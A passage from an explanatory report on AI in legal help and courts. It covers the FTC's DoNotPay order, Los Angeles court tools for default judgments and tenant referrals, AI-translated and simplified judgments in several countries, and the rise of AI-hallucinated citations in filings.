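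The FTC alleges that the service asked for very few facts. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault had to supply only a short phrase about what had happened. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but it answered anything the person typed with the same irrelevant message about account settings. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the person's original phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court.

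DoNotPay also lacked the expertise it had promised. According to the FTC, its employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of the legal documents and advice, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so. Subscribers complained that the service never prompted them for information relevant to their contract claims, overlooked important legal issues and produced documents they couldn't use.

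A few hours of review by a lawyer would probably have exposed the fault in the assault letter. The chatbot had failed to ask necessary questions, so finding the fault did not require checking any citations. The subscriber was the only reviewer, and someone who has never seen a good demand letter may well accept one that is half a page long.

Lawyers' professional bodies did intervene, but slowly. The State Bar of California opened an investigation in November 2021 into whether DoNotPay was practising law without a licence. In January 2022 the chief executive promised to stop calling the service "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC found the phrase still in use in 2023, even after the Bar had formally demanded that the company stop. But the SRA could question Garfield before its launch and can now discipline its solicitors.

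Garfield asks for the invoice and the contract, and a lawyer has apparently read what the model wrote. This doesn't prove that Garfield's documents are more accurate than DoNotPay's, since neither company has published an error rate.

### What the FTC's order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. This evidence must come from tests or studies conducted objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts. The same rule covers any claim that an online product performs a professional service as well as a professional does.

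DoNotPay also had to pay $193,000. At $36 every two months, that would refund a year's subscription to fewer than 900 people. The company must email everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023, send the FTC compliance reports for several years, and create records of matters such as customer complaints for ten years. The order normally lasts 20 years.

The FTC's order against DoNotPay does not require a lawyer to check any document. Two advocacy groups had asked for further requirements, including disclaimers about inaccurate advice and audits before release. In its replies, the FTC (2025) declined because it considered the order's rule on evidence for advertising claims sufficient. DoNotPay therefore has to test its service if it wants to advertise it as equal to a lawyer. It can comply with the order without testing if it makes more modest claims, although state rules on practising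 law may still stop it.

One commissioner thought this limit was right. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that relying on DoNotPay's legal filings could have "ruinous consequences". But he stressed that the case was about honest advertising, and that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively enforcing the lawyers' monopoly against a company that offered accurate legal help or was honest about offering something less.

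The rule on evidence may protect future customers from exaggerated advertising, but it does little for people who already used DoNotPay's documents. DoNotPay must email them to say that the FTC considered some of the company's advertising false, but the email doesn't suggest that they ask a lawyer to check the letter or claim the service wrote for them. For someone who subscribed in 2021, the deadline for suing may already have passed.

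## AI checks on default judgments in Los Angeles eviction cases

A better chatbot, adviser or form doesn't help a litigant who never responds to a lawsuit. Only someone at the court can then catch a mistake in the other side's papers. Stanford Law School and the Superior Court of Los Angeles County are developing AI to help court staff do this.

Their partnership began in 2024 with a study of evictions, and the resulting 2025 report drew on about 150,000 filings. Stanford reports that more than half of the county's tenants facing eviction in 2023 filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment. Landlords filed about 47,000 eviction cases in the county that year, according to Stanford's Rhode Center, which co-leads the project, so roughly 15,000 probably ended in default. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants.

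Some of these tenants may have had a good defence. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a man who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed, then missed a deadline in the fine print. The researcher Daniel Bernal gives another example in the school's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* (2025). Landlords in the city of Los Angeles can't evict a tenant for nonpayment if the tenant owes less than the fair market rent, but one study found that 17% of eviction notices demanded less than that. If the tenant isn't there to point this out, the court may order an eviction that the city's rules forbid.

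### The papers that staff have to check

The AI tool for court staff is called the Default Assistant. Although the project started with evictions, the team built and tested this tool on debt collection cases, so the evidence concerns people sued over debts more than tenants facing eviction. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a similar tool could help with evictions, where staff have to compare leases and rent ledgers, but they haven't tested this.

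Many debt cases come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and try to collect them. Before a California court can give a debt buyer a default judgment, the company must prove facts such as who has owned the debt and when the debtor last paid. Staff at the Los Angeles court receive as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. The average file has 55 pages, and a staff attorney has about four minutes to check it against more than a dozen requirements.

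Worledge and colleagues had law students audit 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, the students found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. They found inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%, and errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before getting a judgment in 32%. These groups can overlap. If the 4% applied to all 30,000 requests, about 1,200 people a year would have a judgment against them that the court should have refused. But the 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true share could easily be 2% or 8%.

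### How the Default Assistant works

The software turns the scanned file into text and retrieves the four or ten pages most relevant to a requirement. GPT-4.1 then picks out the quotes and tables that relate to that requirement. Ordinary software looks for each one in the original file and discards any that it can't find. The model uses the rest to write a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the passages. Staff attorneys and judges make the final decisions.

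This should stop invented quotes, but the model can still misread a real one or miss a page. The tool also has access only to the court file, which in a default case comes almost entirely from the plaintiff. KCRW's *Why so many Californians lose their evictions before trial* describes a family who lost by default and say their landlords never served them with any papers. If the file contained a proof of service that looked valid, a document check would probably pass it. An eviction version of the tool would also miss the collapsed ceiling, because a landlord has no reason to mention it.

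### What the experiment found

Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, then asked each to review 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. Students who were randomly given the Default Assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time.

The researchers report a 6% gain in accuracy, which means that errors fell by nearly half. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports a 53% reduction in errors, but that figure is for a single requirement in an earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026).

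The overall accuracy figure combines missed defects with false alarms, but the table shows them separately. A false alarm here means a student rejected a case that didn't have that type of defect.

| What the defect should have led to | Reviews with such a defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
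| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| A corrected complaint | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

The AI seems to have helped a lot with inflated amounts, where students caught 17 of 18 with it and 11 without it. For the most serious defects, the number caught rose only from eight of 11 to nine. Most of the overall gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which mainly benefits the companies that sue.

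Even the students without AI caught eight of the 11 most serious defects, although the court had granted a default judgment in every one of these cases. The students had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and more time. The reported timings imply that they spent about six minutes on each case. Spending two more minutes on each of 30,000 requests a year would take the court 1,000 hours, less than one full-time post. So a checklist and a little more time might prevent many of the worst judgments without any AI, but nobody has tested this at the court.

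Students who had the Default Assistant noticed most of its mistakes, but they accepted some on points that the unassisted students got right. Users could accept more mistakes after months of mostly good recommendations, as could the supervisors at Citizens Advice, but a four-hour session is too short to show whether they would. In a separate test, the researchers changed the defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and the tool's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

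### The cost of a missed defect and of a false alarm

When a reviewer misses a serious defect in a debt case, the defendant may lose part of her wages over a debt the company had no right to sue for. In an eviction case, a tenant could lose her home. Neither is likely to correct the mistake, since neither responded to the lawsuit.

False alarms mainly harm plaintiffs by delaying their cases. Schwartz (2026), in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, explains that a company whose request has a defect may have to amend its complaint, serve it again and start over, while the court reviews the same case twice. If the defect isn't real, that work is wasted. For a landlord, the delay could mean another month without rent.

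If the court received 30,000 requests, 4% of them had a serious defect, and reviewers performed as the students did, reviewers without AI would miss about 330 defective requests and wrongly reject about 5,200 sound ones. With AI, they would miss about 220 and wrongly reject about 2,600, which is still about twelve wrongful rejections for every missed defect. Experienced staff would presumably reject fewer sound requests, but some imbalance seems reasonable, because a company with a lawyer can resubmit a request much more easily than an absent defendant can contest a judgment.

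Schwartz also warns that a tool used across a whole court can repeat one mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. This matters especially in debt cases, because a few companies file many of them. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts, one debt buyer filed 23% of all 2025 debt lawsuits in the four states with data. If the AI misread that company's standard spreadsheet, the error could affect thousands of people.

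The researchers plan a year-long study at the court to examine the tool's long-term effects on debt cases. They don't appear to have published the study's design. The study would be most useful if the court randomly chose which requests got AI help and experts later audited a sample from both groups, including requests that nobody had flagged.

### Referring tenants to a human

The second AI tool is for litigants who do look for help. Court staff often don't know where to send a tenant, so they may apologise or hand her a flyer listing 40 organisations. The referral tool asks a few questions, such as where she lives, what language she speaks and what stage her case has reached. It suggests about three organisations likely to suit her and explains how to contact them. The team wants to offer it on the court's website, at kiosks and through staff.

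The AI tool suggests organisations, but the tenant chooses whom to call, and the organisation decides whether to take her case. If the tool misses a good match, she may never hear about a lawyer who would have taken her on. If it suggests an unsuitable organisation, she could lose two or three of her ten days to answer, and the organisation has to spend time turning her away. Either mistake is more likely if nobody updates the list when an organisation changes its rules or runs out of money.

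Even perfect referrals wouldn't increase the number of lawyers, so the tool may affect which tenants get help more than how many do. There doesn't seem to be any published test of its accuracy or its effect on cases. Stanford says the team will evaluate the tool in the court but hasn't described how.

The partners are also designing an online dispute resolution platform that will use AI, where landlords and tenants could try to settle without a trial. The court announced the project in April 2026 with ODR.com, a company that runs such systems. Both sides used the court's existing platform in only about 1% of eviction cases, and it produced five settlements in two years, according to LawNext's *Stanford and L.A. Superior Court Unveil Blueprint for Court Modernization* (2025).

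### A trial of notices and text messages

The project's largest experiment tests whether clearer information gets more tenants to take part in their cases; it does not test AI. Bernal and Caspi (2026) planned to include 20,000 eviction cases between April and September 2026, according to their public trial registry entry, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*.

The last digit of the case number determines what the tenant receives. Some tenants get the court's current notice, while others get a redesigned one, with or without links to free copies of the case documents and to an online tool for filing an answer. In half of the cases, the tenant also gets text message reminders. There are ten combinations, each with about 2,000 cases. Court clerks assign case numbers in sequence, so the last digit should be unrelated to the strength of the case.

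The trial has five main outcomes:

- whether a tenant files an answer
- whether the case ends in a default judgment
- whether the case ends in a dismissal
- whether a tenant gets a lawyer
- whether the court issues a writ of possession, the order that allows the sheriff to remove the tenant

About 40% of tenants file an answer under the current notice. With n cases in each of two groups and an answer rate of p, the smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

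2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

For text messages, n is 10,000 and p is 0.4, so the trial could detect a difference as small as 1.9 percentage points. In a county with 47,000 eviction cases a year, that would mean about 900 more answers a year.

No results seem to be available yet, and the study runs until the end of 2027. An earlier Arizona trial gave tenants a link to a website with case information, possible defences, text reminders and automatically completed answers. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*, this help had no overall effect on attendance or case outcomes, and Hispanic tenants became more likely to face an eviction order. The result for Hispanic tenants could be due to chance, but the lack of an overall benefit is discouraging because the help was so similar to that in the Los Angeles study.

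One possible reason is that some tenants know about the case but don't think responding will help. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court*, a paper on an experiment in Philadelphia, distinguishes these tenants from those who don't know they have a court date. A better notice should help the second group more than the first.

### Why court outcomes matter more than ratings

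Satisfaction surveys would miss most of the people this project is meant to protect, because a tenant who threw away the notice has no service to rate. An accuracy score would not show whether the tool helped anyone. The Default Assistant could be right about every document, but no debtor would benefit if staff ignored its warnings or the company refiled a corrected request. Court records show what happened in every case in the trial, whether or not the tenant read the notice.

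The five outcomes differ in how well they show whether a tenant keeps her home. Filing an answer is only a first step. In San Mateo County, near San Francisco, tenants who responded did better than those who didn't take part, according to Stanford Law School's *Evictions on the Rise*, but they may have had stronger cases to begin with. A dismissal could mean that the tenant won, or that she moved out and the landlord no longer needed the court. The writ of possession comes closest to showing who loses a home.

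*No Right to Counsel* (Martin and von Geldern, 2026) examines 970 eviction cases in Washington State, where two local rules were meant to reduce default judgments. Default rates were lower under these rules, but the share of tenants with lawyers did not measurably increase. If the Los Angeles notices have the same effect, more tenants will reach a hearing and face the landlord's lawyer alone. That would improve participation but might not keep many more people in their homes. Bernal and Caspi also hope to use credit records and phone location data to learn whether tenants' finances held up and when they moved.

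### Whether the court stays neutral

Landlords and their lawyers called the 2025 report unfair and unrealistic, according to Daily Journal's *Landlords push back on Stanford study criticizing eviction practices* (2025). The lawyers argued that it ignored the burdens on property owners. The Default Assistant raises the related concern that a court searching for faults in the plaintiff's papers might seem to be acting as the absent defendant's lawyer, since courts normally expect each side to find the faults in the other's case.

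In debt cases, under California law, "no default or other judgment may be entered against the debtor" unless the debt buyer has supplied the required proof. A court that grants a default judgment without checking for that proof fails to do its job, and the failure favours the plaintiff. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that also require courts to confirm the documents in debt cases.

Plaintiffs could also benefit from the tool. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2014), which advises California's legislature, recorded complaints from debt collectors' lawyers that courts took too long to process these requests and charged too much. A tool that makes review faster and halves some kinds of false alarm would help with the delays.

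The case for automated checks is weaker for some eviction defences. Checking that the rent ledger supports the amount claimed is much like checking a debt buyer's records. But Bernal describes the Los Angeles rule against evictions over small rent debts as an affirmative defence, which a tenant would normally have to raise herself. If the court's software checked every file for it, landlords could reasonably object that the court was making the tenant's argument for her. Tenants' advocates could reply that the court shouldn't order an eviction when the landlord's own papers show that the city forbids it. California's legislature could settle the question by requiring landlords to prove that the debt meets the minimum before they get a default judgment, just as it requires debt buyers to have certain records before they get one.

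The referral tool avoids most of this problem because it leaves legal advice to outside organisations. According to the 2025 report, as quoted by LawNext, the tool would spare the court "non-neutral steps". The tool will mostly help tenants because few landlords lack a lawyer, but the court could offer the same service to a landlord who needs one.

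## AI translations and plain-language versions of judgments

A litigant whose case reaches judgment needs to understand who won, what each side must do and by when, why the judge decided that way, and whether she can appeal. AI can translate a judgment, shorten it or put it into plain language, and some courts have started to offer such versions themselves.

Suppose Dana's eviction case went to trial and the judge made this order:

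> The landlord did not keep the heating in working order. The court therefore reduces the unpaid rent from $3,600 to $2,100. The tenant may remain in the apartment, provided that she pays this sum to the landlord by 5 p.m. on 9 September 2026. If she does not, the landlord shall recover possession without a further hearing.

She pastes it into a chatbot and gets this summary:

> The judge agreed that your landlord should have fixed the heating. The court has cut the rent you owe from $3,600 to $2,100, and you can stay in your apartment.

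Nothing in the summary is made up, and it explains the judge's reason well. But it leaves out the condition and the deadline, so Dana might plan to pay at the end of September and lose her home. A translation could do the same damage by changing "provided that" to "and".

Dana can't learn from either text whether she can appeal. The time limit for appealing often comes from the court's rules, not the judgment, so even a perfect summary of this order would omit it. A tool that adds the limit has to get it from another source, and may find an outdated one.

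Many people struggle to understand judgments. For *JudgmentLens* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues surveyed 34 people in China who had been through a legal case and had no legal training. Half rated the difficulty of their judgment 4 or 5 out of 5. Respondents had the most trouble with the parts about which evidence the court had accepted, and 26 had asked a lawyer or a knowledgeable acquaintance for help. One man who lost a case wanted to know why the judge had found his screenshots insufficient, but the general AI tool he tried explained legal terms instead. The sample is small, and people who found their judgments confusing may have been more willing to take part.

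### Translated judgments in India

India's Supreme Court writes its judgments mainly in English, which many litigants don't use. In November 2019 it launched SUVAS, software that translates judgments into other Indian languages. Progress was modest at first, according to Supreme Court Observer, but in January 2023 the court added 1,268 translations to its online reports at once. By September 2024, 36,271 judgments had been translated into Hindi alone, according to India Education Diary's *Supreme Court Adopts AI for Translation and Legal Research*. India's Press Information Bureau now puts the number of languages at 18.

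A committee led by a Supreme Court judge monitors the work and meets regularly with groups of High Court judges. This oversight covers the programme as a whole and doesn't mean that a judge reads each translation. Even at one hour per judgment, checking the Hindi versions would take one person about 22 years.

AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, describes a much stricter process in which judges and language experts verify the terms and citations, editors record their changes, and each translation carries a notice that the English text governs. This would be a good system, but the description comes from a marketing site and no official source seems to confirm it. If editors do record their changes, the court could use those records to work out how often the software is wrong, but it doesn't appear to have published an error rate.

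Officials initially hoped for at least 90% accuracy with less human intervention, according to ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*. It isn't clear what they meant to count. If they meant nine sentences in ten, a translation of Dana's four-sentence order would have about a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake. Current software is presumably much more accurate.

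The committee concentrates on important judgments of the Supreme Court and the High Courts. A litigant can use these to learn what the law is or to find a decision that supports her case, but a tenant who loses in a local court still has to find someone to translate the order against her.

### Case papers in Singapore

Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals hear claims of up to S$20,000, or S$30,000 if both sides agree, and people present their own cases. Court documents must be in English. Since December 2024 the tribunals have offered AI translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using a tool they developed with Harvey, an American legal AI company. At first the tool translated only some court documents, which people reached through a code on their notice to attend. Since March 2025 it has translated everything the parties file, so a shopkeeper can read a Tamil translation of a customer's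 complaint.

The tribunals then added summaries of the points in dispute and of each side's position and evidence. Magistrates got them in September 2025. Litigants have had them since 2 December 2025, according to Singapore Courts (2025).

People seem to have checked the Singapore Courts' case summarisation tool before its release. The courts' *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* describes extensive testing, without giving results, and does not mention anyone reading each summary. *Judge, AI*, an article by the law firm TSMP, explains that the courts sort AI uses by traffic-light colours. Translation and summaries are green, meaning purely assistive, and closer human oversight starts at amber.

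Green is a reasonable category for case papers, because the parties can still correct a mistake at the hearing. Suppose a customer, Mei, files 200 WhatsApp messages, including one in which a contractor agrees to refund S$800. If the AI summary omits that message, Mei will probably notice, since she knows her own case. But the contractor has little reason to mention it, and magistrates also prepare with AI summaries, so if Mei forgets the message, it may never come up.

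A summary of a judgment is riskier because there may be no later hearing where someone could tell Dana that she has missed a condition, and she may not find out until the deadline has passed.

### Versions that judges approve

The Arizona Supreme Court has the most thorough approval process of these courts. Since March 2025, two AI-generated presenters called Daniel and Victoria have explained its rulings in short videos. The justice who wrote the opinion drafts a news release, the whole bench approves its wording, and the justice then prepares a script with the court's communications staff (Fortune, 2025).

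AI may help write the script as well as present it. Chief Justice Ann Timmer told Phoenix New Times (2025) that she gives ChatGPT the opinion and asks for a version at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). She makes "a tweak or two" and sends it to the other justices, who may change it further before they approve it.

The people who made the decision are well placed to spot a misstatement of it. In the first video, Victoria explained that businesses must keep their stores reasonably safe whether or not a hazard is obvious. If the script had limited this duty to hidden hazards, a justice who had just decided the opposite would probably have seen the mistake at once. A justice may find omissions harder to notice because she already knows the missing part and may fill it in without thinking.

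Using the presenters cuts production time from hours to about 30 minutes, though that figure probably doesn't include the time the justices spend reading. Seven justices can approve a script for an important appeal, but a trial judge with a long list of evictions could not ask six colleagues to read a summary of each order.

The format may also be unsuitable, even if the wording has been approved. After an avatar explained a death penalty ruling in a video, Timmer told Phoenix New Times that criticism of the video was "fair" and that the court might add warnings or use different avatars for sensitive decisions.

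An English family judge has used AI to produce something closer to what Dana needs, an explanation written for the people in the case. In *Re B*, Hesford (2026) had to decide how a baby had suffered a fractured skull. Both parents have learning difficulties. The mother reads at the level of an 11-year-old and the father at about that of an eight-year-old. The judge used a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot to turn her judgment into a simple story and a set of bullet points. The lawyers agreed to attach both, and the parents could go through them with intermediaries, who help people with communication difficulties take part in a case.

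Both simple versions convey the central result, which is that one of the parents caused the injury, the judge can't tell which one, and nobody proved that it was deliberate. Neither mentions adoption, although the full judgment records that the council wants B adopted, with no direct contact with her parents afterwards. The story says only that B might return to her parents or live "somewhere else". Leaving adoption out is arguably reasonable because the judge had put off the decision about B's future, but it may well be what the parents most needed to prepare for.

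The story also seems to blur one of the judge's reasons. She found that a parent had injured B through handling that fell below a reasonable standard of care. According to the story, the care was not good enough because something serious "was not properly recognised or dealt with". That describes the parents' response to the injury rather than its cause.

Neither version mentions the adoption plan or any right to appeal. These parents had lawyers to tell them about both, but someone representing herself would have had only the documents. In her note, the judge describes her prompts and the lawyers' agreement, but doesn't say whether anyone compared the simple versions with the original line by line.

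Judges had already written plain-language judgments without AI. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family justice, gives examples going back to 2016, including a judgment in the form of a letter to a 14-year-old boy. It welcomes the AI versions and argues that a judge should make and check them, because otherwise people will make their own. Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first* reports that the learning disability charity Mencap was also pleased. But nobody appears to have tested how much the parents understood.

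Some judges elsewhere could not easily do the same. Quebec's courts let judges use AI to rephrase or translate text they wrote themselves, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against* (Lee, 2026). However, these judges have no approved secure tool, and under their guidelines, they should not put draft judgments into commercial ones.

### Experiments on comprehension

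Plain language helps people with legal documents, even without AI. MIT News describes a 2022 study in which non-lawyers recalled about 38% of a legal text and 45% to 50% of a plain-English version.

Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known test of AI summaries of rulings in *Translating Legalese*. They used GPT-4 to summarise 15 famous US Supreme Court decisions for readers aged about 12 or 13. In July 2023, 120 people each read summaries of about five of the cases. For each case, participants were randomly assigned either the AI summary or one by legal professionals from the website Justia, and then had to identify which way the court had decided.

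Readers answered correctly about 80% of the time with the AI summary and a little over 70% with the professional one. With only two options, a reader who understood nothing would be right half the time. If everyone who didn't know guessed, roughly 60% of readers knew the outcome after the AI summary and 45% after the professional one. The improvement is substantial, but a large share of readers still didn't know who had won.

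GPT-4 worked from the court's own syllabus, an official summary of the decision, because most full opinions were too long for it. This was an advantage, since an ordinary order would not come with a syllabus. Newer models can read the full text. The researchers also told GPT-4 to persuade the reader that the court was right, so that it would not add counterarguments. Such a summary would be a poor guide for a litigant deciding whether to appeal.

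How well an AI summary performs also depends on what it is compared with. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly gave criminal justice students either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then set them a typical class assignment. Students with the summary gave less accurate and less complete answers. An AI summary can therefore work better than a difficult professional summary for a simple question about the outcome, but still leave out details from the original that a litigant also needs.

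*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial. The Google team used its Gemini model to simplify 31 short texts, aiming to keep all the information. The 4,563 participants each read texts on one subject and answered multiple-choice questions. For the 806 who read legal documents, such as housing papers and contracts, simplification raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 percentage points.

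The researchers call the gain for legal texts significant, but the true gain may be smaller than reported, or zero. The trial's estimate for medical texts, which came from a similar number of people, had a margin of about six points either way. Across all subjects, the share of correct answers rose from 44.3% to 48.2%, so readers of the simplified texts still got more than half the questions wrong. The readers were paid survey-takers with no stake in the texts, and a tenant would presumably read her own court order more carefully.

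Readers of the simplified legal texts also became significantly more confident in their answers. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension. Extra confidence could harm Dana, because she might have gone back to the order if the summary had left her unsure.

Chen and colleagues tested software, also called JudgmentLens, that breaks a full judgment down into a summary, a timeline, a chart of the reasoning and a table of which evidence the court accepted. Each item has a button that opens the judgment at the relevant passage and highlights it, with the surrounding paragraphs still visible. Sixteen people without legal training read two 14-page theft judgments, one as an ordinary PDF and the other in JudgmentLens. They then answered five questions about matters such as the outcome, the evidence and any deadlines.

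With JudgmentLens they finished in 10.4 minutes on average, compared with 14.7 for the PDF. They rated their understanding at 5.45 out of 7, up from 3.95. Their scores on the questions rose from 7.75 to 8.81 out of 10, but with so few people this could easily be chance. The software clearly saved effort and made people feel they understood more, but a bigger study would have to show whether their understanding actually improved.

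None of these experiments gives a rate at which lawyers found factual errors in the AI versions. Ash and colleagues had a legal professional read every summary, and that reader was satisfied with them. Guidroz and colleagues used another AI model to grade how faithful the simplifications were. Chen and colleagues checked the facts, rulings and obligations in the AI versions by hand before showing them to anyone. The closest figure is the error rate for the Money Advice Trust's letters, but those letters summarised phone calls, which are messier than a written order.

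### Four ways to check a summary

The checks differ in who does the work and in whether they would rescue Dana's deadline.

| Check | Would it catch the missing deadline? | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge approves the summary | Probably, if the judge compares the two texts | Some of the judge's time on every case | Courts use it, but nobody seems to have measured what judges miss |
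| A translator corrects the AI's version | Yes, if the translator works through each sentence | The most skilled time, especially for rare languages | No published error rates from India |
| Sentences link back to the original | Only if Dana clicks | Building the tool, then little per case | One small experiment on speed and comprehension |
| A notice that only the original has legal force | Only if she then reads the original | Almost nothing | No test on judgments |

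Checking a text carefully before approving it can take a long time. In *Gavel* (2026), a study of AI summaries of court cases, annotators needed about an hour to mark which of 26 kinds of information one long summary contained. A judge who knows the case would be much faster, and a short order needs far less checking. But *Re B* suggests that even a judge who takes an interest in the result can let an important omission through.

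The best evidence so far is for links, but it concerns only comprehension. The researchers had already checked what participants saw, so the experiment couldn't show whether links help people catch mistakes. One participant also complained that a link opened several passages at once.

A link from the summary to the order can't point to something the summary left out, but it could still help Dana by accident. If she clicked on "you can stay in your apartment", the link would take her to the sentence in the order that continues with "provided that she pays". This works only if the tool shows the whole sentence and she checks it, which she may not do because the news is good.

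The notice is mainly useful for settling disputes, because it makes clear which version counts if the Hindi and English versions of a judgment differ. It does little for a reader who wanted the other version because they can't understand the original. The advice experiments also gave no reason to expect that general warnings would make people check more.

Two cheaper measures might protect the deadline better. Ordinary software could list every date, sum of money and "if", "unless" or "provided that" in the original, and flag any that are missing from the summary. This would have caught Dana's problem, but it would miss a correct date placed next to the wrong obligation. Courts could also put a standard box at the top of every order, where the judge writes who must do what and by when, what happens if they don't, and the last day to appeal. An AI could then explain the rest of the judgment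 and leave the box unchanged. Nobody appears to have tested either idea with litigants.

### When the litigant makes her own summary

By default, the judge doesn't see a private chatbot's summary of a judgment, and no translator corrects it. The summary usually comes with only a general warning about mistakes. Some chatbots can point to passages in an uploaded file, but the user often has to ask for this.

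Chen and colleagues also had their 16 participants read a third judgment with the help of DeepSeek, a general Chinese chatbot. One said that without practice from the earlier cases, they would have been "like a headless fly". Another didn't know what to ask because they couldn't tell which points were important. Participants who wanted to check an answer sometimes had to search the whole document again. When participants ranked the three ways of reading for decisions that matter, none put the chatbot first, while five chose the plain PDF. Participants always used DeepSeek last and with a different case, so this isn't a fair comparison of the tools.

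Some people also worried about giving a chatbot their judgment because it may contain private details about their family or debts. If the court provided a translation or plain-language version, they would not have to decide whether to share the judgment with a chatbot.

Dana can check the order herself without knowing any law, by searching for every date and dollar amount and making sure she understands what each one is for. She would find the 9 September date in less than a minute. This check can also help people who read no English, because they can look for the same numbers in the translation and ask about any that are missing.

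## Court rulings and proposed laws on who must check AI output

Courts generally hold litigants responsible for checking whatever they file, even if a chatbot wrote all of it. Some legislators and court committees now want the companies and organisations behind the tools to do more of the checking.

### Two warnings about long filings

In September 2026 a judge had to deal with a skeleton argument that ChatGPT had drafted. A skeleton argument is meant to be a short outline of the points a party will make at a hearing. According to Exall (2026), a barrister who writes about civil procedure, this one ran to 300 pages and 132,000 words, although the limit was 20 pages. The litigant remained responsible for the document and had to comply with the rules.

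At 250 words a minute, a judge would need almost nine hours to read those 300 pages once, compared with about 35 minutes for 20 pages of the same density. A litigant can notice an excess of 280 pages without legal training, but only if they know that the limit exists.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal gave a broader warning in October 2026, in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*. A self-represented party had told Justice Susan Griffin that he relied on AI to prepare his submissions. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that she replied that judges can't give unlimited time to irrelevant AI-generated submissions, and won't always have time to explain why an argument is baseless.

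Griffin was concerned about filings in general, which she finds increasingly long, aggressive and sometimes incomprehensible. She suspects that AI wrote at least some of them, but she did not identify any particular AI error in the case. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor in Ottawa, told Mach that judges and tribunal members elsewhere in Canada have described the same thing. These are impressions, and some American judges find AI-assisted papers easier to deal with.

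If other judges follow Griffin, litigants will get less help from the court in finding their mistakes. Ray, the warehouse worker with the possible age discrimination claim, could file forty pages of argument about unfairness and lose without learning that the questions about his retirement were what mattered. Backhouse Jones' *AI in employment tribunal claims* (2026) reports that the employment judge in a British case, *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, observed that short submissions in a party's own words help a tribunal more.

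### What the false-citation database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of rulings about AI hallucinations in court papers. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded the database on 12 October and found 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) concerned self-represented litigants and 587 concerned lawyers. A year earlier, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) found 160 entries for self-represented litigants and 114 for lawyers. The combined total has therefore grown more than fivefold, while the split has hardly changed.

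The British figure is similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of his 100 entries as involving litigants in person. That category includes lawyers representing themselves and companies without a lawyer. Some of the 100 entries are only suspected AI errors.

Neither collection can show how often self-represented litigants file false citations, or whether they do so more often than lawyers. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a ruling only if the judge discusses the use of AI more than in passing, and usually only if the judge found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. If nobody notices an invented case, or the judge notices but doesn't mention it, the database gains no entry. Charlotin finds rulings through referrals and searches, and his coverage is best in the United States,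 where court records are easier to get. Even there, a busy eviction court may decide a case like Dana's without a written ruling that anyone could find.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The 885 entries are few compared with the 41,490 self-represented cases that federal courts alone received in fiscal 2025. They are a minimum count, though, because they omit false citations that nobody caught, and the ones that judges believed may have done the most damage.

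The numbers also seem to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI, which is plausible, especially since more people now use it to write court papers. But part of the recent drop may come from delays in finding rulings. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases recorded so far for the fourth quarter, so some were probably older decisions. Judges may also be less inclined to write at length about mistakes that no longer surprise them.

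### The same duty for everyone

The first argument for holding everyone to the same standard is that the harm doesn't depend on who filed the document. An invented case can mislead a judge whether it comes from a law firm or a tenant. The other side has to spend time looking for the case, and may not have a lawyer either.

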